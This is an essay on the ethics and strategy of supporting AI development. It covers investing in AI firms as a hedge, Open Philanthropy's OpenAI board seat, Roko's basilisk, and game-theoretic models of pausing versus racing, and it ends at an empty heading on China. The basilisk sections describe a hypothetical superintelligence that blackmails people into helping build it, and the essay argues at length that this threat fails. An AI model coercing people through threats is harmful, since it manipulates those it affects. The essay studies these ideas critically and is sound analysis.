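Christiano (2019) argues in *Analyzing divestment* that the first dollar of divestment is extremely effective. An investor with a well-balanced portfolio loses almost nothing by holding slightly less of one company, so even a small reduction in harm is worth it. But the first dollar of mission hedging costs just as little for the same reason, so a donor still has to compare the harm done by her purchase with the good she could do with the profits.

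For a rough comparison using the invented example, suppose again that buying $1 billion of new shares adds only $200 million to the field's funding. If the whole field spends $500 billion a year and progress is proportional to spending, the purchase speeds up AI by about three and a half hours. If each day of speedup adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, the purchase adds about 0.0015 points.

Suppose that $100 million would pay for the outside evaluator that lowers every developer's risk by half a point. A donation of $300,000 would then cancel the harm. This estimate is surely too optimistic, because evaluators lack skilled people and access as well as money. But even if donations achieved only a hundredth as much, $30 million, or 3% of the investment, would be enough. On these numbers, the acceleration matters much less than whether the investor gives the profits away.

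### Profits that come too late

A hedge is useless to the mission if nobody can spend the money in time. A donor whose shares rise sharply only a few weeks before dangerous AI arrives will find few researchers free to hire. Dickens thinks hedging works only if AI has a large effect on the economy well before it becomes dangerous. Shares in private companies can also be hard to sell quickly.

This reduces k in the model. If money would be ten times as useful in the early future, but the donor has only a one-in-ten chance of spending it in time, k averages 1 and the donor has no reason to hedge.

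AI shares would be worthless after human extinction. Mission hedging could still work, because it aims to fund prevention beforehand, but only if the share price rises before the catastrophe. A serious accident short of extinction could also make AI shares crash when safety work most needs money.

### Profits that change the investor's mind

Roth Tran notes that if a foundation's endowment depends on a company it opposes, the staff may fight that company less hard, because the endowment pays their salaries. The problem is worse for AI. An effective pause would probably cut the value of AI shares, so a donor who holds many of them has a financial motive to believe that a pause is impossible, or that dangerous AI is far enough away for the shares to rise further before she sells.

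Putting the shares into a charitable fund would not remove the conflict of interest, and neither does an employee's pledge to donate. It would help more to set a rule in advance for selling, such as selling a quarter of the holding each time the price doubles, and to have someone who owns no AI shares carry it out.

Avoiding AI shares altogether could also hurt her mission. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would do ten times as well as the overall market. A safety movement that had sold all its AI shares would then have much less money than one that had kept some. People who do not want to profit from something they think is wrong can still reasonably refuse to invest, and Roth Tran's full model includes that discomfort as a disadvantage of investing.

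### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Some funders pay for influence instead of profit. In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) says the foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not from the work the grant funded. The foundation thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only worked on reducing risk.

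Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic. These ties made it harder for the foundation to judge OpenAI impartially, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that OpenAI's real gain was approval, because a leading safety funder was now publicly supporting it. That is a real drawback, and no estimate of how many months AI development is sped up includes it.

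It is hard to say what the seat achieved. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, someone who had gone over the history with Karnofsky said Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. The commenter added that legal reasons might limit what could be shared. No one in the discussion identifies a decision he changed, although the foundation had planned to look for, among other things, concrete differences in OpenAI's activities.

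The same commenter saw almost no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More likely, it would have run short of money earlier and created its for-profit company before 2019, or its first donors would have given more. If so, the grant did little to speed up AI development and may even have delayed OpenAI's move into commercial work. Another participant objected that AI research is partly luck, so more money buys more attempts at a breakthrough. This is true, but OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, and the $30 million grant was 3% of that.

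Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. If a majority of the board could not enforce that decision, a single seat would have given its holder little power in a serious conflict with the company's leaders.

### The first investors in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and has funded work on AI risk for many years, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also took part. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, and in March 2023 he signed the open letter that asked developers to pause.

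Early investors affect a company far more than people who buy its shares on an exchange, because their money funds its research directly when it has few other backers. If Anthropic could easily have raised the same sum from investors who did not care about safety, Jaan Tallinn's investment did little to speed up AI development, but it also did little to create a careful developer. If Anthropic could not easily have replaced his money, he is partly responsible for both the faster development and the careful developer.

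In the base example, the careful developer raises total risk by 0.3 points. An investor responsible for a tenth of the developer's existence is therefore responsible for 0.03 points. If every $100 million given to outside evaluators lowers risk by half a point, he could cancel his share by giving them $6 million. If donations achieve only a hundredth as much, he would need $600 million, which only a hugely successful investment could provide.

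Anthropic's value rose about 95-fold between 2023 and February 2026, and so did its early investors' holdings, less the dilution from new shares. AI progress sped up over the same period, so the investment paid off when a mission hedger would have wanted it to. But this is a single case, picked out after it succeeded, and the gains do nothing for safety until the owners sell their shares and give the money to people who can use it.

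## Supporting an AI for fear of its reprisal

Someone who helps to build a dangerous AI for fear of its retaliation is trying to protect only herself. She needs to know whether helping would keep her safe, which she cannot learn from the test for risk to the world.

The fear comes from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. It is named after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because reading the argument supposedly puts the reader in danger. Some people have found the idea distressing, but most of those who have examined it, now including Roko, think it fails.

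### What Roko wrote

Roko's post is gone, but long extracts survive. LessWrong's page on the episode reproduces the central passage, as does RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article hostile to the blog. Roko imagined that humanity builds a benevolent superintelligence, designed to pursue what people would want if they thought it through. Because more than 150,000 people die every day, such an AI would count each day of delay as a great loss. He suggested that it might have committed in advance to punishing people who knew about the risk of human extinction but gave less than all their disposable income to preventing it. Donors who foresaw this would give more, making the good outcome more likely.

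The threat applied to a small group, perhaps the less generous half of those already helping. People who had ignored the problem would not be punished. Roko added that giving more out of fear could backfire, because the AI would have even more reason to punish someone who thought that way. His own solution was to buy a lottery ticket and resolve to donate the winnings. On one interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of the donor would win and donate the money.

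Roko did not want anyone to build this AI. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) points out that he meant the threat as an argument against the design. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring the developers a mob instead of donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". Popular retellings, such as one in The Conversation, leave this out, and in the version most people know, helping to build the AI looks like insurance against punishment.

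Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the blog, replied on 24 July, according to the references in Beth Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its comments within hours, and banned the subject. He said the post had already harmed some readers and feared that somebody might find a variant that worked. He later said he had never thought Roko's version was right and called the deletion "a huge mistake". The ban, which lasted until October 2015, made the idea famous and led outsiders to assume that the blog's users believed it. It also removed many of the counterarguments that anxious readers needed.

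### What the threat needs

Suppose Lena has read about the basilisk and wonders whether to support AI development just in case. She has reason to worry only if all of the following are true.

1. Somebody builds the AI.
2. The AI can identify her, or simulate her accurately.
3. It gains from her having predicted that it would punish her.
4. It actually carries out the punishment.

Many people expect somebody to build a superintelligence. Lena's fear requires the much more specific prediction that this superintelligence will care who helped to create it and will reason in the unusual way the threat depends on.

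In the 2010 discussion, the AI might arrive long after Lena's death and punish a simulation of her. It would have to reconstruct her from information that mostly no longer exists, and she would have to care about the copy as much as about herself. If the AI arrives in her lifetime, it could look up what she did. The assumption that it could punish her is therefore easier to accept for someone who expects superintelligence soon.

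The AI gains nothing by threatening Lena if she would help anyway or refuse regardless. Her influence on when the AI arrives may also be slight. The novelist Charles Stross argued that if an AI emerges through many rounds of self-improvement, blaming individuals for its late arrival is like blaming a dictator's great-great-grandmother for his crimes.

Suppose Lena gives the first assumption a probability of 50%, the second 10%, and the third and fourth 1% each, where each figure assumes that the earlier assumptions are true. The probability that all four are true is then 1 in 200,000. These numbers are invented, but the combined probability falls quickly in any similar chain of assumptions. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* notes that added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, and the basilisk story is very detailed.

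### How a later AI could affect an earlier choice

The AI cannot change the past, so Roko needed a theory in which the AI's policy could matter to someone who lived before it. That theory grew out of a puzzle the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960.

A highly accurate predictor offers Lena two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed one holds either $1 million or nothing. She may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, or left the box empty if it expected her to take both.

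Under causal decision theory, the standard account, Lena should consider only what her choice causes. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever the closed one contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, while people who take both average $11,000.

Yudkowsky proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory. It holds that Lena should choose as if she were deciding what every accurate model of her will do, including the model the predictor used, so she takes only the closed box. This doesn't require anything to travel backwards in time, because her way of making decisions already existed when the predictor studied it, and it produced both the prediction and the choice.

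The same idea lets two agents cooperate without a contract. Suppose two identical copies of a program each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Both defect if they follow causal decision theory. But if each recognises that the other will make the same choice, both cooperate and each gets $9 more.

In Roko's argument, Lena becomes the predictor, and she predicts what the AI will do. Suppose she could read the code of an AI that nobody had switched on yet, and she saw that it would hurt her unless she had left it money. She would then have a reason to pay. An AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to punish her afterwards for not paying, and she would see that in its code. An AI that followed a theory like Yudkowsky's might punish her if she didn't pay, because seeing that policy in its code is what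 would lead her to pay.

### Nothing to gain, and no way to check

The obvious objection is that once the AI exists, punishing Lena uses up resources and gains it nothing. Under causal decision theory, this objection is decisive. Yudkowsky, in a 2014 explanation that LessWrong reprints, did not think it was enough on its own, because an agent that keeps its promises even at a loss might also carry out its threats at a loss. The AI might also have an ordinary reason to punish past refusers, to frighten people who could still oppose it. But it could frighten them more directly by punishing present opponents, and a superintelligence with power over everyone would hardly need a reputation for punishing refusers.

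Lena's lack of knowledge about the AI is a bigger obstacle. The AI would do best if she believed the threat and helped, and it then never punished anyone. It would have a reason to follow through only if she could tell a real threat from a bluff. She can't, because the AI's code does not exist yet, and she could not understand a superintelligence's code if it did. Her belief will be the same whether or not the AI later punishes people, so punishing them does nothing to secure her help. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

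People who still take the basilisk seriously reply that Lena does not need to understand the AI's whole mind. She and the AI only need to follow the same simple argument, that a threat of punishment brings in help. But the AI can follow that argument and still decide not to punish anyone. Lena can see from the argument why an AI might want her to believe in the threat. To know that the threat is real, she would also need to know that nothing else in the AI's reasoning overrides the argument, and she does not know its reasoning in that much detail.

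### Refusing every threat

Lena can also decide never to give in to threats of this kind. If the AI predicts her correctly, it would gain nothing by threatening her. If it predicts her badly, its treatment of her does not depend reliably on what she does, so helping might not protect her either.

Readers who worry that they heard about this policy too late can still adopt it. They need no oath or early start, because the policy consists of what a person actually does. If Lena does not help, an AI that predicts her correctly will predict that she does not help, whenever it makes the prediction. She is also free to ignore a decision theory that requires her to obey imaginary blackmailers.

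Yudkowsky has a related rule for bargaining. Suppose he and another person can share $10 if they agree on how to split it, and get nothing otherwise. He thinks $5 each is fair. If the other person insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below five in six, so the other person averages slightly less than the $5 they would get from a fair split. By the same reasoning, someone who is owed nothing and only makes threats should get nothing.

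The policy has limits. LessWrong's page acknowledges that nobody has worked out a formal theory of how to be immune to blackmail, or shown which of the newer decision theories would give in to it. Refusal also removes the motive for a threat but doesn't guarantee safety. A government that never pays ransoms gives kidnappers less reason to seize its citizens, but it may still lose a hostage to a kidnapper who doesn't believe it will refuse. Likewise, an AI might punish Lena along with everyone else because it expected other people to give in.

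### AIs that punish the helpers

The basilisk resembles Pascal's wager, an argument for religious belief that Blaise Pascal made in the 17th century. Pascal argued that if God exists, belief brings eternal reward and disbelief may bring eternal punishment, so even a small chance that God exists outweighs the modest sacrifices of a religious life. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who punishes people for pretending to believe out of self-interest. In 2020 Roko himself made the comparison and said that the basilisk fails for the same reason.

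One can easily imagine AIs that would instead punish people for helping. One might punish people who had helped its rival. Another might care about human beings and blame Lena for speeding up a dangerous technology to protect herself. A third might single out people who had given in to threats, because they had shown that threats work on them.

The worried reader can reasonably answer that the opposing possibilities need not cancel exactly. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI that punishes people who didn't help, and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of one that punishes people who did. Helping then lowers the chance of punishment by one in ten million. If the punishment is a billion times as bad as the burden of helping, that reduces the expected harm by a hundred times the burden, so Lena should help.

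However, if the second chance is 1.1 in a million, she has an equally strong reason to refuse. Her decision then depends on a difference of one in ten million between two guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Defenders say the familiar version is more likely because more people have thought of it, but its popularity reflects what frightens people and is only weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. Giving in may also raise the chance of the first kind of AI, since such an AI would threaten only people it expected to obey.

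A rule that lets a terrible enough punishment outweigh any probability, however small, is also flawed. Anyone could control Lena by describing a punishment bad enough to make up for how unlikely it was, until somebody else described a worse one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. They disagree about how best to change the rule, but few think people should give in to such threats.

### Being frightened without giving in

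The argument can upset people who are fairly sure it is wrong. Roko's post mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea, and RationalWiki's editors wrote their article after distressed readers emailed them for help. In a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong, 8.8% said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, another 11.8% said they had but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4% said they had not. The respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not represent the whole community.

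Some people who remain worried think the distress itself strengthens the threat. If the idea still disturbs people after years of counterarguments, they reason, an AI could expect some of them to comply. But an AI gains nothing from Lena's fear unless she acts on it, and she can be anxious for months without doing anything it would want. *Roko's basilisk* advises readers in her position to spend time with people outside these discussions and to see a therapist if the anxiety persists, because therapists often treat fears that a patient knows to be unreasonable. This advice is sensible, and she can follow it without settling any question in decision theory.

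### Two people deciding whether to help

So far Lena has been deciding alone, but the AI can punish her only if somebody builds it. Suppose that only she and one other person, Omar, could build it, and that help from either is enough. Helping lowers a person's payoff by 1. If the AI is built, it will certainly punish anyone who knew about it and refused to help, lowering their payoff by 10. The first number in each cell is Lena's payoff and the second is Omar's.

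| | Omar helps | Omar refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lena helps | −1, −1 | −1, −10 |
| Lena refuses | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both refuse, nobody builds the AI and nobody suffers. But if Lena expects Omar to help, she is better off helping too. Her expected loss from refusing is 10 times the chance that he helps, so she should help once she puts that chance above 10%. If each thinks there is an 11% chance that the other will help, both will help build an AI that neither wanted.

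The table assumes that the AI always carries out its threat, which strengthens the case for helping it. If the AI did so only 5% of the time, Lena's expected loss from refusing would be at most 0.5, and she should refuse whatever Omar does.

The decision theory behind the threat also gives Lena and Omar a reason to refuse. If they reason in the same way, they will make the same choice, so the two cells in which they choose differently can be ignored. Each loses 1 if both help and nothing if both refuse, so they refuse. Abstaining together is harder for companies, because each gives up profits by doing so.

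Partial support is the worst choice here. In Roko's version, the AI punishes people who gave something but not enough. If Lena tries to hedge by giving a tenth of her income, she helps create the AI and is still among those it would punish.

In reality, companies may build a superintelligence whatever Lena and Omar do. If that AI were certain to punish people who hadn't helped, refusing would no longer keep them safe, and helping would look better. But the AI would also need their help much less, and threatening them could at most bring it into existence slightly sooner. It would have a reason to punish refusers only if enough people gave in to make the policy worthwhile. Suppose it gains ten times as much from one frightened helper as it loses by punishing one refuser. The policy is then worthwhile only if more than one in eleven of the people who know about the threat give in.

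Only people who help because of the threat count towards that share. An engineer who works for a frontier developer for the salary, or to make AI safer, would do so without the threat. There is little sign that the threat motivates many people. Many websites describe the basilisk as an argument for giving money to AI research, but Bensinger noted in 2015 that they never cited anyone who had used it that way.

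## Partial support compared with slowing down

People who stay out of AI development can campaign to slow everyone down, and a company that keeps building can promise to stop if its rivals do. Supporting AI development is justified only if it is better than these alternatives and than doing nothing.

In the example, if each month of delay removes 0.3 percentage points of risk, slowing the whole field by two years would cut the risk from 20% to 12.8%. In the version where a careful developer lowers its rivals' risk to 19%, support cuts the total risk from 20% to only 19.55%. A campaign to slow the field would reduce risk by as much if it raised the chance of a two-year delay by just over six percentage points.

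One campaigner can't bring about the delay alone, just as one engineer can't create a careful developer alone. The two strategies also affect each other. If a careful company reassures legislators that the industry can regulate itself, and this lowers the chance of the delay by more than about six percentage points, the company does more harm than good. Warnings from the company that raise the chance by that much do more good than the rest of its work.

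### Was slowing down dismissed too quickly?

In December 2022 Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the AI safety movement had rejected slowing down without examining the idea. People had told her that nobody can stop a valuable technology. She answered that societies have held back many, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and many kinds of medical research. She also argued that slowing down doesn't require a world treaty, since researchers can change projects, funders can move their money and companies can publish less.

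Grace also questioned the claim that leaving an arms race is too risky for anyone. In an ordinary race the winner gains something. If the winner will probably die along with everyone else, racing makes no sense even for a selfish competitor.

Her historical examples vary in strength. Human cloning offered no country a military advantage, so giving it up was easy. Nuclear power is a better comparison because it was valuable, but France and China kept building reactors while other countries held back.

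Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had explained earlier that year why the movement did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. He argued that a campaign to shame them would most damage the companies that shaming could influence, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies slowed down, less careful ones would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have superintelligence built by OpenAI in 2040, by Facebook in 2044 or by China in 2048.

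Alexander made up these dates, but they can still be used to answer his question. The careful developer's risk is six points lower than an ordinary developer's, and 20 months of delay also lowers risk by six points, so Facebook in 2044 would be much safer. But the leading companies are now weeks apart, so the delay from a careful company dropping out lowers risk by perhaps half a point, which makes Alexander's argument stronger in 2026 than when he made it.

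He also feared losing the goodwill of the companies, which employed safety researchers, gave them the newest models and might help to draft regulation. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, but he thought they might come to see a movement that tried to shut down their field the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Some campaigners now accept that drawback. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to proceed. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she calls Carlsmith a sellout and says that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Her side is still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office. The article also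 reports that a man arrested in April, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Alexander had warned that violence was the surest way for the movement to lose all its support.

Criticism from insiders seems to have had much smaller downsides. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, attended a conference of AI researchers and policy staff that autumn. In *The Curve Bends You*, he credits the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the events around them with alarming company employees and getting the attention of the public and Washington. The companies did not respond by closing their safety teams. But Coxon called Anthropic's efforts sincere, so we can infer little from his reception about how companies would treat a movement that called their staff sellouts.

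### A halt that covers everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most demanding case for slowing down in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would use the world's resources to pursue them, and humanity would not get a second chance to get them right.

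Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international treaty that monitors advanced chips and bans research into more powerful AI methods. They suggest that nobody should have more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 outside monitored sites. Countries would have to enforce the treaty against those that refused to sign, by destroying a data centre as a last resort.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the careful developer's 14% and its rivals' 20% should both be close to 100%. The left side of the test, q × (r − c), is then almost zero, and any acceleration makes support harmful. So their dispute with Anthropic is mainly about whether care makes much difference, and secondarily about how likely a treaty is. Yudkowsky and Soares have far less to weigh against the treaty's benefits than someone who thinks care cuts the risk by a third, who has to consider a small danger of war and the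 loss or delay of AI's benefits.

Asking everyone to halt is different from asking careful people to stop first. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander argued against the second demand, which he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Mowshowitz recounts in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause, or "Plan A", but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he argues, the world depends on "Plan C", in which careful companies get as far ahead as they can and use their lead to work on safety. If all the careful people have quit by then, nobody will be there to carry it out.

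Alexander gave a really good version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. He reached this guess by roughly halving another guess, his overall 25% estimate of the chance of doom, because a well-run Plan C would be better than what he expects to happen. Oliver Habryka called it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thinks people who quit and raise the alarm help Plan A, and perhaps even Plan C. He agrees with Alexander that it would be a mistake to prepare only for a pause.

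### Building under duress

In November 2026 Soares addressed people who say they build advanced AI only because others would build it anyway. He argued that anyone who builds under duress must also do everything possible to change the circumstances. A hostage who drives the getaway car has an excuse, but that excuse weakens if he passes a police station without trying to stop.

His demand is useful because outsiders can check whether a company meets it. A company acting under duress would publicly call for a halt covering everyone, pay for research into verifying one, and support laws that bind both it and its rivals. Anthropic has called for binding laws but has not asked for a halt.

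Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first reason describes building under duress. The other two would still hold if every country agreed to stop, so Soares's demand does not apply to someone who builds for those reasons.

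In January 2026 Amodei criticised people who "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that such language makes a halt harder to discuss, while Amodei treats continued building by others as a fact. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who told a reporter that some of those building AI want somebody to stop them but feel they can't stop on their own.

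### Stopping if the other side stops

Suppose two equally advanced companies, Alder and Birch, are each deciding whether to pause. The first to finish a powerful AI wins a prize it values at 12, and the other gets nothing. The AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case both get nothing. If both pause and finish later under shared rules, each gets 8.

If only one races, it is sure to win, so its payoff is 12 × 0.5, or 6. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 3. Each cell lists Alder's payoff first.

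| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 8, 8 | 0, 6 |
| Alder races | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Alder does better by pausing if Birch pauses, and better by racing if Birch races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side prefers mutual restraint but will not stop alone, so everything depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the chance that Birch pauses, Alder should pause when

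8p > 6p + 3(1 − p)

which means when p is above 60%. Two companies that each put the chance at 55% will race, although both would rather have paused.

If the chance of catastrophe falls to 20%, racing alone is worth 9.6, and racing together is worth 4.8 to each. Trust no longer helps, because Alder does better by racing even if it is certain that Birch will pause, and the same is true for Birch. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up with 4.8 when they could have had 8.

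With these payoffs, the game changes from one type to the other when the chance of catastrophe passes one in three. This is a milder version of Grace's point about races that kill the winner. Because of this threshold, persuading a company of the danger can do more than persuading it that its rival is honest, but both companies have to be persuaded of the danger. If Birch still thinks the risk is 20%, it will race whatever Alder does, and Alder would be right not to trust it.

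Dislike of a rival makes agreement harder, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The table assumes Alder gets nothing if Birch builds a safe AI. If each company instead valued the other's safe success at 4, the trust needed at a 50% risk would fall from 60% to 50%.

### What checking would change

The analysis so far assumes that a company that pauses finds out too late that its rival cheated. If inspectors can detect a secret training run early enough for the honest company to resume, the cheater no longer wins for certain, though its head start still raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62.5%. A pause then requires much less trust.

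| Chance that the AI causes a catastrophe | Trust needed without checks | Trust needed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No level is enough | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 15% |
| 75% | 23% | 6% |

The first row matters most because in that case checks turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The companies only need to know that they would gain little by cheating. They don't have to think better of each other or become more pessimistic about AI.

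Large training runs are fairly easy to detect because they need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would find it harder to notice a better method that a few researchers had tested on a small cluster. Inspectors would also need somebody to act on what they found. Karpf points out that banks accept resident supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects the industry to capture its monitors, partly by hiring them.

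### A lead as a bargaining chip

Supporters sometimes say that a careful company must stay ahead to have any influence over a pause. This argument has some merit, because a promise to stop means little from a company that could not have built the dangerous system anyway.

The game shows how a lead could help bring about a pause. Suppose the risk is 50%, nobody can check for cheating, and Alder would win three out of four open races. Birch now gains so little from racing that it will pause if it sees at least a 43% chance that Alder will keep its word, instead of 60%. If it puts that chance at 50%, the lead makes it willing to pause. But Alder now has more to give up, so it needs a 69% chance that Birch will keep its word. A company that builds a lead in order to negotiate a pause may therefore become less willing to accept one.

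Building the lead can also damage trust. If Birch watches Alder race ahead and lowers its trust from 50% to 40%, it will refuse again. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this is the main fault of Plan C. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) argues that the plan amounts to the same thing as a nationalist plan to dominate AI, because both sides of such a race call themselves the good guys and accelerate. Buterin asks whether the world would be better if everyone acted this way, a test he learned from Alexander's older essays. If every developer that considered itself careful raced for a lead, none of them would have one.

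Alexander could answer that some developers are more careful than others, and that a rule for everyone should not ignore the difference. But a rival has to judge from the outside, where a careful developer's data centres look the same as a careless one's. It can judge a company by whether it kept its past promises, so Anthropic gave rivals a reason to trust it less when it removed its pause commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the commitment, and that breaking it made later coordination harder between companies and with governments.

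### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can avoid the risk of stopping alone by promising to stop only if its rivals do. If such promises were binding and everyone could see who had kept them, a company would lose nothing by signing, even in the prisoner's dilemma. Alder gets 8 if Birch signs too, and otherwise races as before.

In March 2026 a group called StopTheRace.ai asked the companies for this kind of promise. Alexander writes in *Open Thread 424* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed informally to something like it. Anthropic was interested, but its new policy did not commit the company to it, and its June pledge depends on every rival slowing down too.

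That condition is hard to meet. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of joining, all five will join only about a third of the time. A promise that took effect once the two or three closest rivals had joined would be more useful, though riskier for the company making it.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, thinks conditional promises are also harder for companies than they look. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he points out that a company has to decide whether its rivals have really stopped, or would stop if it did, and that the evidence will be ambiguous. Companies seldom act on such evidence, and it is simpler for them to tell their own staff to stop.

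He therefore proposes that a company pause first and resume if nobody follows. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, move researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and work with others on a shared definition later. This partly answers Anthropic's argument, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". If nobody followed, those developers would set the pace for a few weeks, and the company would then resume with a somewhat smaller lead.

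No company has tried this. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November is about the right length, but it depends on Anthropic's own safety work and not on what its rivals do, so the rivals have no particular reason to respond.

### What the proposals of 2026 bind anyone to do

There were more attempts to slow AI down in the second half of 2026 than in the previous three years. By the start of December none of them legally required any developer to slow down.

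| Proposal | What it seeks | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | US government capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination | Nothing, as it is a request |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Outside evaluators, then limits agreed among democracies, then coordination with China | Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators; nobody promised a limit |
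| US–China channel, September | Reports of AI incidents, and further talks | Neither country has to slow down |
| OpenAI's perplexity figures, November | A shared measure of progress | Nothing, as no limit is attached |
| Amodei's five principles, November | A federal law | Nothing yet; Anthropic calls its own steps experiments |

Altman wrote in September that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it can prohibit competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

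The five principles are more specific. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
2. The government or licensed outsiders test and audit the models, and the authorities can block an unacceptable one.
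3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. A much more capable model has to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that passes a given level of capability without meeting matching safety standards.

The fifth could slow the field a lot or hardly at all, depending on where the agency sets the levels. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay doesn't suggest what they should be. It is also unclear when any of this might reach Congress. In October, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz that the company was still working out whether and how to turn its ideas on pacing into legislation. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

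Critics attacked the principles from both directions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports objections from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He complained that Amodei, despite saying a lot about aligning AI, says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. The article adds that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so a pacing agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI would not be enough.

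OpenAI's proposal instead addresses how to tell whether anyone has slowed down. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI asked other developers to publish their models' perplexity too. Perplexity restates a model's pretraining loss, or prediction error, in a more intuitive form. If a model typically gives a one-in-eight chance to the piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is eight, and a better model scores lower. Once the figures are public, developers might agree, for instance, not to lower perplexity by more than a set amount each year.

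A base model's perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same test text. But much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which it does not measure, so a developer could respect a perplexity limit and still keep advancing quickly. The limit would work better as one of several measures, with evaluators inside each company to confirm that the published number belongs to its best model.

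### The China objection

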